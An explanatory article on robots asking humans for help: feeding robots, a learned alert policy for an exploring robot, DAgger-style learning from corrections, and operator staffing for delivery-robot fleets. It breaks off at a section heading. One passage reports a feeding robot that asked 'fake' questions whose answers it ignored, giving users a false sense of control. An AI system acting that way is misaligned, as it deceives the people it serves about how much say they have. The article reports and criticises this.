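Banerjee and colleagues argued in 2024 that a robot's requests for help can give people a sense of agency, the feeling that they control what happens. But their score treats every question only as a burden, so the robot would gain nothing by asking a question the person was glad to answer.

How much control a person loses depends on which questions the robot stops asking. Few people mind who chooses the angle of a fork, but they are more likely to mind who chooses the next bite and when it comes. If the robot stops asking about those things to save the person effort, it makes those choices for them. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) notes that earlier studies of feeding robots found that user control, minimal communication and unobtrusive help are all important. A robot that gives people control by asking questions can't easily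 provide all three.

Fang, Yang and colleagues object in *Beyond Failure Recovery* that robots which ask only when stuck leave people passive for long stretches. In their system, the person sets a desired level of involvement and a limit on workload, and the robot asks extra questions if involvement drops too low. Nine of ten participants preferred it to the 2024 method, and they were more satisfied with their sense of control. All ten found the workload acceptable with both methods. None of the participants had mobility limitations, so they wore resistance bands to simulate them.

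However, the researchers call about 52% of the questions in that study "fake". For example, the robot asked what shape a piece of food was but didn't use the answer. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be deceptive. It also makes people feel they have control when they don't, and the robot could instead have asked which piece they wanted next.

Some robots give people control without asking them anything. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) describes a feeding robot whose user wears glasses that detect chewing and speech, so that the robot waits until the person is ready for another bite. Of the 15 comments about control, 11 described feeling in control. When the glasses missed that someone was still chewing, that person again had the burden of watching the fork. Only two of the 17 people who tried the robot had motor impairments.

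Having someone else answer the questions would save the user effort but might leave them with less control. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 young adults to imagine using different household robots. On a five-point scale, participants' sense of agency was about two points lower with a robot steered by a remote professional than with one they steered themselves. It was about 0.9 points lower with a robot that acted alone but followed their own instructions.

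That favours letting people set their preferences in advance. *FEAST*, a feeding robot that users can personalise, took this approach, and two care recipients each adapted it successfully over three meals at home. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) studies how people with paralysis can tell a robot, in ordinary language, how fast to move, how close to come and how often to notify them. Such settings need to stay easy to change. One participant in Fang and colleagues' study started with a high level of involvement and lowered it twice before finishing the plate.

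## A robot explorer that asks only when help is likely to work

The feeding robot's rule for asking accounts for how tiring a question is, but not for how likely the answer is to be good. That hardly matters when the person is looking at a plate of fruit. But a remote operator looking at a half-finished map of a tunnel can easily send a robot the wrong way, and the interruption then does no good.

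In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) measured how much such help improves a robot's exploration. They showed 27 people the same simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Each person could place one waypoint per tunnel, and the researchers then continued the simulation from there. Waypoints from experienced operators, and from people with some background in robotics, helped the robot cover more ground than it did alone. Waypoints from novices made no clear difference. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with anyone's help.

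The novices who rated their confidence were about as confident as the experienced operators (7.0 and 6.8 out of 10), so a robot can't rely on people to hold back when their help won't work. Most of the 27 participants, especially the novices, preferred a robot that asks for help to one that leaves them to notice trouble.

The benefit of help also varied in field tests with real robots. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) had two expert operators and a team of robots search for hidden objects. The teams found 90 of 96 objects when the operator could intervene and 81 when the robots explored alone. Most of the gap came from one pair of missions in which an obstacle had narrowed a passage. There, the robots found 7 objects alone and 14 with an operator. In several other pairs, the operator made little difference.

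### Two predictions

Jiang and colleagues trained their tunnel robot to recognise when help makes a difference. At each step, the robot either carries on alone or sends an alert, which the operator may ignore.

The robot bases this choice on its recent history: its speed, how far it has moved, how much ground it has explored and how long ago it last sent an alert. It also uses a series of costmaps, which mark where driving is difficult or risky in its immediate surroundings. The robot needs this history because a robot that has just paused looks the same in a single snapshot as one that has been stuck for a minute.

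A neural network condenses this history and makes two predictions, each between 0 and 1:

- **Autonomy:** how much progress the robot will make if it carries on alone.
- **Helpfulness:** how much progress will follow if a person steps in.

The network learns to estimate helpfulness and autonomy from records of past missions. It learns helpfulness from how much new ground the robot explored after each intervention, and autonomy from periods when the robot drove itself, excluding time spent following a person's waypoint. Because helpfulness is based on results, an operator who answers every alert within a second but keeps sending the robot into dead ends would score low.

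The simplest way to use these predictions is for the robot to ask for help when autonomy is low and helpfulness is high. Under this rule, a robot facing rubble with a clear path to one side should ask, but not one wedged so tightly that no waypoint could free it. The operator would surely still want to know that the second robot is stuck.

Jiang and colleagues built this simple rule only for comparison, with both thresholds set at 0.2. In their own policy, the network has a third output that estimates the long-term value of asking and of carrying on, and the robot picks the option with the higher value. The two predictions influence this choice only indirectly, by training the network to extract the relevant parts of the robot's history.

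### Learning from old missions

The value of a choice is the total reward that the robot can expect after it, with later rewards counting for less. Jiang and colleagues set the rewards like this:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot explores new ground alone | +1 |
| The robot explores nothing new alone | −1 |
| It asks, a person helps, and it explores more ground | between 6 and 11 |
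| It asks, a person helps, and it makes no progress | −1 |
| It asks, nobody helps, and it stays stuck | +1 |
| It asks, nobody helps, and it makes progress anyway | −1 |

The reward for successful help is 1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−extra area)), with the area in square metres. It comes to 8.3 for one extra square metre and 10.5 for three.

The penalty for an unneeded alert, in the last row, applies only if nobody responds. If the operator responds and the robot then moves on, as it would have done anyway, the robot earns at least 6. Suppose the operator always responds and h is the chance that progress follows. Asking then earns at least 6h − (1 − h) on average. Carrying on earns at most 1, so asking has the higher immediate reward whenever h is above 2/7, or about 29%, even if the robot is certain to make progress alone. Unlike Ask4Help's reward, this one also has no fixed penalty for interrupting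 somebody.

The trained robot asked for help less often than this arithmetic suggests, perhaps partly because of how it was trained. It learned entirely from records, without trying out alerts on people. This spares people many pointless interruptions but makes mistakes harder to correct. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a learner that overrates an action would ordinarily try it and discover the error. A learner limited to fixed records can't do this, and it tends to choose overrated actions because it prefers those with the highest estimates.

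Conservative Q-learning, the method that Jiang and colleagues used, counters this by adding a penalty during training. With two possible actions, one version of the penalty is

log(e^Q(ask) + e^Q(carry on)) − Q(the action in the record)

where Q is the estimated value of an action. Suppose that the robot carried on in the recorded mission, and that the network values carrying on at 2. If it values asking at 5, the penalty is 3.05. If it values asking at 1, the penalty is only 0.31. Training therefore pushes down the value of an action that the records rarely contain, unless the recorded rewards support a high value. People in the 27-person study could intervene only once per mission, so requests for help were probably rare in the records, and the penalty would have made the robot more reluctant to ask.

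The records came from 134 simulated missions based on that study. Jiang and colleagues added interventions generated with a model of how the study's participants placed waypoints, which gave them more than 99,000 training sequences.

### Simulated helpers

The researchers then compared four policies in 100 simulated runs on new maps. Simulated novice operators answered the alerts in half the runs and simulated experts in the other half, always immediately.

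The first of the four policies, the threshold policy, sent an alert if the robot moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The second was the simple rule based on the two predictions. The third was LinUCB, the bandit method used by the feeding robot, and the fourth was the full learned policy.

| Policy | Area explored with expert help (m²) | Area explored with novice help (m²) | Progress in the 10 seconds after an alert: expert / novice (m²) |
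|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 199 | 190 | 7.1 / 5.3 |
| Two predictions | 219 | 205 | 9.4 / 6.9 |
| LinUCB | 224 | 206 | 9.9 / 8.0 |
| Learned policy | 232 | 217 | 15.0 / 12.0 |

Compared with the threshold policy, LinUCB explored 25 m² more with expert help and the learned policy explored 33 m² more, so much of the gain in area didn't require the full learned policy. The learned policy's advantage was clearer in the amount of progress after each alert.

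The published averages imply that the threshold policy sent roughly 24 alerts per run to experts and 40 to novices, while the learned policy sent 11 and 13. Under the threshold policy, a bad waypoint leaves the robot stuck and triggers another alert, so novices got more requests even though they were less able to help.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a version without the helpfulness prediction. It explored about 7 m² less than the full policy with expert help, but only 1 m² less with novice help. The smaller gap with novices is a little surprising, since predicting whether help will work should matter most for them. Still, the prediction seemed to improve the timing of alerts, since progress after each alert to a novice was 12.0 m² with it and 8.1 m² without it.

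A robot that makes progress after an alert might have freed itself without the person's help. To check this, the researchers picked 40 moments at random and continued the simulation from each one twice, once with help and once without. The robot explored 7.7 m² more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0). This is good evidence that help was useful in the simulation, but it doesn't show that the policy picks the best moments to ask. Testing that would require comparing the benefit of help when the robot asks with the benefit when it stays silent.

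### Twenty people and a Spot robot

Jiang and colleagues next tested the policy outdoors on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. The course had narrow passages and obstacles, and the robot sometimes got stuck or went back and forth without exploring anything new.

Twenty people, most of them novices, each supervised the robot in three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with threshold alerts and one with learned alerts. They followed the robot on a map and could place waypoints to help it. They also had to check photos of objects the robot had detected and accept or reject its labels. The photos kept coming throughout each session, so nobody could simply watch the robot.

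| Average per session | No alerts | Threshold alerts | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts that succeeded | – | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Area per alert (m²) | – | 49.8 | 73.1 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Recovery time (seconds) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |
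| Usefulness of alerts | – | 5.21 | 5.29 |

The robot explored 14% more ground with learned alerts than with threshold alerts, and 19% more than with no alerts. Workload was also lowest with learned alerts. None of these differences is likely to be due to chance. The result is more impressive because the policy had learned only from simulated missions.

The differences in recovery time, trust and usefulness could easily be due to chance, though recovery time came close to statistical significance, and a study of 20 people could miss a real saving of three seconds. People rated the two kinds of alert as almost equally useful, even though more of the learned ones succeeded. Jiang and colleagues suggest that trust was slightly higher with threshold alerts because people could see what triggered them, as the robot had stopped before it asked for help.

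The network's predictions were also fairly accurate. Its predicted helpfulness scores averaged 0.63, and the actual scores averaged 0.65. But the participants' average scores were close together, so this provides little evidence about whether the robot could tell a good helper from a bad one.

### When silence takes more attention than alerts

People found the robot that never asked for help the most tiring to supervise, even though it would score best on a count of requests. They had to notice for themselves when it got stuck, so they kept looking away from the photos to check the map. Participants said the alerts reduced this checking. One wrote, "Great to have assistance while I was verifying objects".

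Suppose, for illustration, that a person without alerts looks at the map for two seconds in every ten, or 120 seconds of a ten-minute session. If responding to an alert takes five seconds, 17 alerts take 85 seconds and 10.7 take about 54. But alerts save time only if people trust them enough to stop checking the map. For someone who keeps checking just as often, the time spent on alerts is added to the 120 seconds.

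Crude threshold alerts lowered the average workload score by 7.8 points, and learned alerts lowered it by another 4.3. Jiang and colleagues report no separate test of threshold alerts against no alerts, so the evidence that alerts reduce workload is stronger for the learned ones. If the pattern holds, though, a team with no data for training a policy could still get much of the benefit from a simple timer.

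The result fits Hart's point about the workload of tasks that involve watching. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) supports that point with behavioural tests, brain measurements and people's own reports. According to *Attune* (2026), which presents a tool for studying robot operators' attention, some operators of deployed robots monitor camera feeds continuously and others respond to alerts.

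By contrast, people using the feeding robot reported the least mental workload when it never asked them anything. This is probably because they could let the robot fail and wait for it to try again, whereas Spot's operator had to find the failure and fix it.

Robinson and colleagues' field tests fit this explanation. Their two operators reported more mental demand, time pressure and effort when they could intervene than when they only had to confirm the objects the robots found. Supervising a silent robot seems tiring mainly when the person is responsible for rescuing it. The evidence is limited because there were only two operators and they always did the session with interventions first.

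The second task, checking photos, probably affected the workload ratings too. In *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* (Said, Gozdzik and colleagues, 2020), hospital staff reading patient monitors rated their workload higher when the researchers distracted them with sums. Spot's operators rated the whole session, photos included, so their scores don't show how tiring a silent robot would be for somebody with nothing else to do. The published results also leave out how accurately people checked the photos. If they checked less carefully in some sessions, part of the gain in exploration may have come from giving the photos less attention.

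### Fewer alerts or better ones?

Area per alert rose by 47% with learned alerts, but this number is misleading. It is the total area explored divided by the number of alerts, and the robot explores most of that area without help. Sending fewer alerts therefore raises the score even if the robot explores no more ground. A robot that explored 569 m², the average without alerts, and sent one useless alert would score 569 m² per alert, almost eight times the learned policy's score.

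Across all sessions, average area increased by a factor of 1.14 and the average number of alerts fell by a factor of 1.59. On a logarithmic scale, the fall in alerts therefore accounts for nearly four fifths of the improvement in this ratio.

A fairer measure would count only the ground gained by adding alerts:

(area with alerts − area without alerts) / number of alerts

This gives (596 − 569) / 17.0, or 1.6 m² per threshold alert, and (678 − 569) / 10.7, or 10.2 m² per learned alert. The sixfold ratio is very rough because the small gain from threshold alerts could be partly chance. The better evidence for the learned policy is that the robot explored more ground with fewer interruptions.

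The success rate has a similar but milder problem. An alert counted as successful if a person intervened and the robot made measurable progress before the next alert or the end of the session. The robot had about 35 seconds on average to make that progress when there were 17 alerts in ten minutes, and about 56 seconds when there were 10.7. Some of the rise in the success rate from 47% to 63% may therefore come from the extra time. The simulation avoided this problem by measuring progress over a fixed ten seconds, and the learned policy still did about twice as well there as the threshold policy.

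Taken at face value, the success rates mean that the learned policy mostly cut useless alerts, which fell from about nine per session under the threshold policy to about four, while useful alerts fell only from about eight to about seven.

It's still unclear how much of the lower workload came from better timing and how much from fewer alerts. Siwek and Świetlicka separated these effects in their hospital simulation by adding a control that gave robots the same number of jobs but chose them at random. They found that almost all the benefit of predicting when staff could help came from using robots less. But when they compared two prediction rules at the same number of jobs, the rule that took staff time into account chose better. The Spot study had no such control, though a threshold policy adjusted to send about 11 alerts per session would be simple to add.

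### Longer shifts and experienced operators

The Spot sessions lasted ten minutes, which is too short to show how people cope with alerts over a working day. *Underload on the Road*, a study of partly automated driving, notes that people's ability to spot rare events falls mainly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off. The Spot sessions ended before that point, so a robot without alerts might do even worse on a longer shift.

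Alerts might lose some of their value too. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, had 131 students supervise four simulated drones for two hours, with software suggesting answers to their surveillance tasks. On the harder task, the students' accuracy fell over time, especially when the software was right only 60% of the time. They also followed its suggestions less as the session went on. An operator may similarly start to ignore alerts after hours of unproductive ones.

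Wohleber cites an earlier analysis of 20 studies, which found that automation less than 70% reliable was worse than none. In the Spot study, people did better with alerts even though both success rates were below 70%. The two figures measure different things, because an alert can be right that the robot is stuck and still fail if the operator ignores it or places a bad waypoint. A missed drone target also can't be recovered, while checking on a robot that turns out to be fine takes only a few seconds.

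The results may not apply to experts either. In the 27-person study, experienced operators gave the robot more time to recover by itself and were more willing to step in without being asked. They may already have seen the problem when an alert arrives. Jiang and colleagues found gains with simulated experts, but those experts intervened only when the robot asked, so they never had to notice a problem themselves.

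Each participant also had just one robot. Even the learned policy sent an alert about once a minute, so an operator with ten such robots would get one roughly every six seconds.

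## One operator for many robots

Ten robots that each sent an alert every minute would leave an operator no time for anything else. Whether one person can look after ten robots, or only two, depends mainly on how long each robot works alone and how long it then needs help. The classical estimate is

robots per operator = (time alone + time needing help) / time needing help

If a robot runs alone for ten minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, one operator can look after (600 + 30) / 30 = 21 robots. Helping all 21 in turn takes ten and a half minutes, so the operator returns to the first just as it gets stuck again. Robotics researchers call this number fan-out. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses the term in its work on teaching many robots with the help of a few people.

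### Why one person can't serve 21 robots

The estimate assumes the operator can switch between robots instantly. If the operator needs ten seconds to take in each new scene and another ten to leave it, each request occupies them for 50 seconds, and the estimate falls to (600 + 50) / 50 = 13.

The estimate also assumes that the robots get stuck in turn. In reality two may call within seconds of each other, and then none for five minutes, and the operator can't use the quiet minutes to get ahead. A standard queueing model shows how much this matters. In the model, the time between a robot's requests and the time each request takes both vary at random, with the same averages of ten minutes and 50 seconds:

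| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 13 seconds |
| 8 | 58% | 43 seconds |
| 13 | 85% | 2 minutes |
| 21 | 99% | 7 minutes |

The number of robots one operator can watch therefore depends on how long a robot can wait for help. A seven-minute wait is acceptable for a vacuum cleaner stuck under a sofa, but not for a robot delivering someone's dinner. Sacra's *Queue Reliability Powers Ground Delivery* quotes two executives of Coco Robotics, a delivery-robot company, who say that having one operator watch ten robots is "not usable" if one robot stalling adds five minutes to the other orders.

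Operators can shorten the wait by sharing robots. In the same model, a stuck robot waits 43 seconds on average when two operators have eight robots each. If they share all 16, the wait drops to 19 seconds, because neither sits idle while the other has a queue. According to Sacra's *One Operator Manages Many Robots*, Coco reassigns idle operators to other robots, even in other countries. Its system hands over control in under 300 milliseconds, but the operator still needs a few seconds to understand the scene.

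Sharing works only if the robots get stuck independently. It did little good when a blackout stopped taxis all over San Francisco at once.

### Learning from corrections

A company can also make its robots need help less often. If a robot runs alone for 20 minutes instead of ten, and each request still takes 30 seconds, the formula gives 41 robots per operator instead of 21. In practice the gain may be smaller, because a robot probably learns to handle the easy problems first, and the remaining ones take longer. If the average request grows to a minute, the formula gives 21 robots again.

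Behavioural cloning trains a robot to copy recordings of a person doing the job. Its weakness is that the person rarely makes the robot's mistakes. Once the robot drifts a little off course, it is in a situation the recordings don't cover, so it makes a larger mistake and drifts further.

The DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) algorithm deals with this by letting the robot act during training and recording what an expert would do in the situations the robot gets into. In one version, a weighted coin toss decides at every step whether the robot carries out the expert's action or its own. This works when the expert is a program, but Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that a person whose steering only sometimes takes effect experiences it as a lag and may overcorrect, and the robot then learns from the overcorrections.

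In their own method, HG-DAgger (for "human-gated"), a person watches the robot, takes uninterrupted control when it gets into trouble, steers it back to safety and then returns control. Only these recoveries go into the training data. Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a car that had to weave between parked vehicles, in simulation and with a real car and simulated obstacles. In simulation, it learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavioural cloning, measured by collisions and how often the car left the road. By the last round of training, the car needed so few rescues that the experts supplied less data than planned.

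HG-DAgger still needs somebody to watch constantly and react quickly, so it doesn't help one person serve more robots. EnsembleDAgger instead lets the robot ask for help when several copies of its control program disagree about what to do. But it came with no way to choose how much disagreement should trigger a request. Kelly and colleagues suggested learning this threshold from people by recording the disagreement each time a person takes over and averaging the last quarter of the records, when the robot is nearly trained. They used the threshold only to judge the finished control program, and left its use during driving to future work.

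### Fewer switches

LazyDAgger builds on an earlier method, SafeDAgger, in which the robot predicts how far its next action would differ from the person's. The robot asks for help when the predicted difference rises above a threshold and takes back control when the difference falls below the same threshold. If the difference stays close to the threshold, the robot can ask for help, take back control and ask again within seconds.

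Hoque and colleagues fixed this in LazyDAgger by using one threshold for the robot to ask for help and a much lower one for it to take control back. While the person is in control, LazyDAgger also compares the robot's proposed action with the person's actual action instead of predicting the difference. On three simulated walking and running tasks, it switched control 60% less often than SafeDAgger. With a real robot smoothing fabric, it again switched 60% less often and also succeeded more often.

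Fewer switches can mean more work per switch. In simulated fabric smoothing, LazyDAgger needed more supervisor actions than SafeDAgger. The trade-off is worthwhile only if each switch takes long enough, and Hoque and colleagues report the break-even point for each experiment.

The calculation is simple enough to do with figures from their next algorithm, ThriftyDAgger. When a simulated robot arm learned to thread a ring over a peg, ThriftyDAgger averaged 0.88 interventions and 43.6 human actions per successful run. SafeDAgger averaged 3.89 interventions and 19.8 actions. If L is the time for switching in and out, measured in actions, ThriftyDAgger takes less of the person's time when

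0.88 × L + 43.6 < 3.89 × L + 19.8

which means that L has to be above 7.9. For somebody who has to walk over to the robot, or even put down a cup of coffee, it surely is. For somebody already holding the controls, SafeDAgger would be less work.

### A budget for interventions

ThriftyDAgger asks for help in two kinds of situation. One is a novel situation, which it detects by disagreement between copies of the control program, as EnsembleDAgger does. The other is a risky one, in which the robot estimates that it is unlikely to finish the task. The estimate comes from a second network trained on earlier successes and failures, and

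risk = 1 − estimated chance of success

The person sets a budget, such as 1% of steps, and the software sets the thresholds for novelty and risk at the levels that only 1% of past situations exceeded. In the ring task, novelty triggered a request on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%, so the 1% budget applied roughly to each trigger, not to their sum. Hoque and colleagues suggest that a company could lower the budget at night, when fewer operators are available. That would protect the operators, but the robots wouldn't get stuck any less often.

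After training, the ThriftyDAgger robot placed the ring without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. ThriftyDAgger probably did better partly because it had more human data to learn from. Not counting the initial demonstrations, it collected about 4,150 human actions during training, while HG-DAgger collected about 1,700. On a second task, stacking blocks, ThriftyDAgger again collected more human actions but did no better than HG-DAgger (52 successes against 56).

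In the experiment more relevant to staffing, ten people each supervised three simulated ring-threading robots. With the robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. If several robots needed help, people attended to them in the order they had asked. With HG-DAgger, people didn't play the game because they had to watch all three robots.

| Average per session | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
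|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Rings placed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | – | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Seconds spent operating robots | 533 | 448 | 415 | 365 |
| Length of session in seconds | 793 | 613 | 610 | 626 |

ThriftyDAgger did best on every measure of work done. On two NASA-TLX scales, people also rated it and LazyDAgger as less mentally demanding and less frustrating than HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. They disliked keeping track of three robots at once under HG-DAgger. With SafeDAgger, they complained that the robot kept asking for help in very similar situations and that they couldn't make progress in the card game.

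But people using ThriftyDAgger spent 58% of the session operating just three robots. Each robot needed about 122 seconds of help in 626 seconds, so the formula gives a ceiling of five robots per person, without allowing for switching or waiting. These robots were weak, having started from only 30 demonstrations, but five is still far fewer than a fleet.

### Fleet-DAgger: who gets help first

With three robots, a queue in order of arrival is good enough. With a hundred robots and ten people, somebody has to decide which robots get help at all, and each decision also affects what the whole fleet learns, because all the robots run the same control program. Fleet-DAgger is a family of methods for making this decision. At every step it does the following:

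1. It gives each robot a priority score and sorts the robots by score.
2. People who are in the middle of helping a robot stay with it for a minimum time, so that they don't jump back and forth.
3. People who have finished that minimum stay on if their robot still has a high priority.
4. Everybody else goes to the highest-scoring robots that have no helper.
5. Robots with a score of zero get no help, even if somebody is free.

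The methods in the family differ in how they score the robots. Hoque and colleagues' preferred version, C.U.R. (for constraint, uncertainty, risk), gives top priority to robots that have failed and can't continue, such as a walking robot that has fallen over. Uncertain robots come next, followed by robots likely to fail soon. But early in training, C.U.R. leaves fallen robots on the ground. Their control program is still so poor that they would soon fall again, so people's time is better spent showing the others how to walk.

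To compare methods, the researchers defined return on human effort:

return = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total time people spent helping)

Here M is the number of people and N is the number of robots. In the experiments, the reward was the number of tasks completed, and one unit of helping time was 100 steps. If ten people and 100 robots complete 800 tasks with 399 units of help, the return is 0.1 × 800 / 400 = 0.2. If they complete 1,000 tasks but need 799 units of help, the return drops to 0.125, because the 200 extra tasks took about as much help as the first 800.

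This measure counts the time people spend helping but not the time they spend on call, and it rises when a team adds idle staff. If ten more people join the first team and do nothing all day, M doubles and the return rises to 0.4, although the company now pays twice as much in wages. The measure is therefore useful for comparing methods with the same staff, but misleading for deciding how many people to hire.

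### What 100 robots learned

The main experiments used 100 simulated robots and ten supervisors over 10,000 steps. In the three tasks, a humanoid had to walk, a four-legged robot had to walk, and a robot hand had to turn a cube. C.U.R. had the highest return on human effort in all three, up to 8.8 times that of a competing method. It also completed the most tasks during training.

Hoque and colleagues then ran the trained robots for another 10,000 steps, during which people could still restart failed robots but could no longer steer them. This is a better test of whether a fleet will stop needing the same help.

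| Tasks completed after training | Humanoid | Four-legged robot | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded demonstrations only | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| Help for random robots | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Help for uncertain robots first | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |
| The supervisor itself | 894 | 293 | 21,609 |

The top row is strong evidence for learning from corrections. The robots in that row got extra demonstrations that took supervisors as much time as C.U.R. did, and the humanoid still never completed its task.

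The evidence for choosing carefully which robots to help is weaker. When robots were helped at random, with about the same amount of supervision, the humanoid performed almost as well as it did under C.U.R., and the robot hand performed better. For training, the amount of correction seems to matter more than which robots receive it. The priority rule matters more while the fleet is working, since a robot that has fallen over does no work until somebody restarts it.

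The researchers also varied the number of supervisors from one to 50. With only one, robots fell faster than the supervisor could restart them, so that person would have had no time to teach the fleet. Having too few supervisors early in training can therefore keep a fleet dependent on help. In the two walking tasks, 25 supervisors did about as well as 50, and ten gave the highest return on human effort. The formula for that return favours larger teams, which makes the result for ten more convincing.

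All these supervisors were programs that could switch between robots instantly and always interpreted the scene correctly. The return was higher with a minimum intervention of five steps than with one step or with 20 or more. People who need time to take in each scene would probably do better with longer interventions.

In the only test with people, two of the researchers supervised four real robot arms that pushed a cube around a board, with three short runs per method. C.U.R. came first by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suggest that uncertainty was a poor guide to which robot needed help, because people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes.

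### From algorithms to fleets

The DAgger algorithms date from 2011 to 2022, and robots have improved a lot since, but the idea behind them is still used. For example, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy's 2026 robot arm learns from the takeovers it asks for.

Companies collect more corrections because their operators make them every working day. Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean food-delivery platform Baemin, trains its pavement robots on data they gather on real streets. It also tests new software on virtual roads, which has cut outdoor testing time by 40%, according to 류 (2026), in *배민 배달로봇 '딜리', AI로 골목길 배우고 가상도로서 실력 검증*. The company's head of robotics, Kim Byung-oh, describes the process as gradually transferring decisions from people to the system. That sounds like learning from corrections, though the company hasn't said how much of the training data comes from interventions.

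The service began in February 2025 with four robots around one grocery store in Seoul's Gangnam district. 변 (2026) reports in *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* that one operator could look after two or three robots at first, more than ten by April 2026, and more than 20 by December. Interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of their original level.

Trips also became 17% longer between March 2025 and October 2026. If the fall in interventions covers roughly the same period, interventions per kilometre fell to about a ninth of their earlier level.

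### What 99.2% leaves out

The best-known figure from Seoul, which Woowa Brothers announced on 2 December 2026, is that the robots cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, adds in the headline that remote staff steer the robot through "every crosswalk, jam and stuck wheel". Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, covers the announcement in detail but does not mention staff steering the robots through every crosswalk.

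The rule would also be hard to reconcile with the 0.8% figure. On a 2 km trip, 0.8% is 16 metres, about the width of one five-lane road. A robot crossing Gangnam would use up those 16 metres at its first big junction. Staff might approve each crossing and let the robot drive itself over, which would not count as steering.

Those 16 metres could be one intervention or eight, and the difference matters a lot to the operator. Suppose the trip takes 25 minutes, which is about the average delivery time in July 2026 according to 전 (2026), in *장마철에도 25분만에 '띵동'…로봇, 배달시장 '게임체인저' 부상*. Suppose also that the operator drives at one metre per second and needs ten seconds to switch in and ten to switch out:

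| | One intervention of 16 m | Eight interventions of 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Distance without intervention | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Time driving | 16 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Time switching | 20 seconds | 160 seconds |
| Operator's time per trip | 36 seconds | 176 seconds |
| Robots per operator, by the formula | 41 | 8 |

The same 99.2% could mean that one operator can in theory serve 41 moving robots, or that one can serve eight. The average may also hide large differences between trips. For example, if nine trips out of ten need no help, the tenth needs help for 160 metres.

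A measure based on distance doesn't count help that involves no driving. An operator who looks at a junction and tells the robot to wait spends time and attention without driving the robot. A robot can also wait behind a parked van for five minutes until somebody answers and keep its perfect score.

Interventions per delivery would be a better measure, but Woowa has published only that they fell to an eighth, without giving the actual figures. An operator would still have steady work if they fell from eight to one, but very little to do if they fell from 0.8 to 0.1.

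### Twenty robots, but how many moving?

The figure of 20 robots per operator needs similar care, because most of the robots can't be moving at any one time. The fleet has only about 20 robots, so one person apparently now covers all of them. Together, the robots travel a little over 7,000 km a month, working 14 hours a day. At the speed in the example, 2 km in 25 minutes, that distance takes about 1,470 hours of driving, spread over 420 hours of service. On average, then, three or four robots are moving at once, probably more at mealtimes and fewer in mid-afternoon.

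With that few robots moving, one operator could cope even in the worse case. Across the whole fleet, people drive the robots roughly 56 km a month, about as far as the robots drove themselves in a month when the service began. If each intervention covers 16 metres, the operator would handle about eight an hour and be busy 8% of the time, which leaves room for other work. If each covers two metres, the operator would handle 67 an hour, more than one a minute, and be busy 41% of the time.

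The rise from two or three robots to 20 also doesn't measure how much better the robots drive. At launch, operators had to watch every robot continuously on a screen. The monitoring system now gives them a specific task when a robot needs one, and Lee reports that the company credits this change for its gains. Woowa thus moved from human-gated to robot-gated help. People can watch only a few robots at once, however well the robots drive, so the change would have raised the number even if the robots had learned nothing.

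The announcement includes no figures on how long robots wait for an operator, but long waits would have made the delivery times it reports difficult to achieve. The time from dispatch to pickup fell by 17% while trip distance grew by 17%, so each kilometre took about 29% less time. Part of the gain may come from faster robots, since a lighter model introduced in the summer can legally travel at 15 km/h and its predecessor was limited to 10 km/h.

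### Staffing a larger fleet

In an interview with 전 (2026), *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*, Kim expects robot delivery to become profitable at 2,000 to 3,000 robots nationwide. A fleet of 2,000 would need 100 operators on duty at 20 robots per operator, or about 800 at the launch ratio of two or three. A large pool of operators would even out the requests, as in the queueing example, but each operator would get twice as many if the robots spent twice as much of the day on the road as the Seoul fleet does.

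The next expansion will probably bring new kinds of trouble too. Woowa plans to send robots to apartment doors in Seoul next year, according to *Baemin’s delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own* (Lim, 2026). The robots will have to use lifts and pass through shared entrances, where two years of data from pavements may not help much. A robot stuck in a lift doorway can also delay people throughout the building, rather than the few pedestrians it would block on a pavement.

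Serve Robotics, an American company with more than 2,000 delivery robots, announced in December 2026 that a new driving model had cut supervisor interventions by a third. Rojas reports that the model also made the robots more than 50% faster in difficult, crowded places. Whether one person can now supervise more robots depends on how the company counted interventions. If they fell by a third per kilometre, a robot that travels 50% faster needs as many interventions per hour as before (2/3 × 1.5 = 1). Each robot could deliver more orders per shift, but the operator couldn't supervise more robots.

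## Remote assistance for driverless taxis and the wrong answer in Austin

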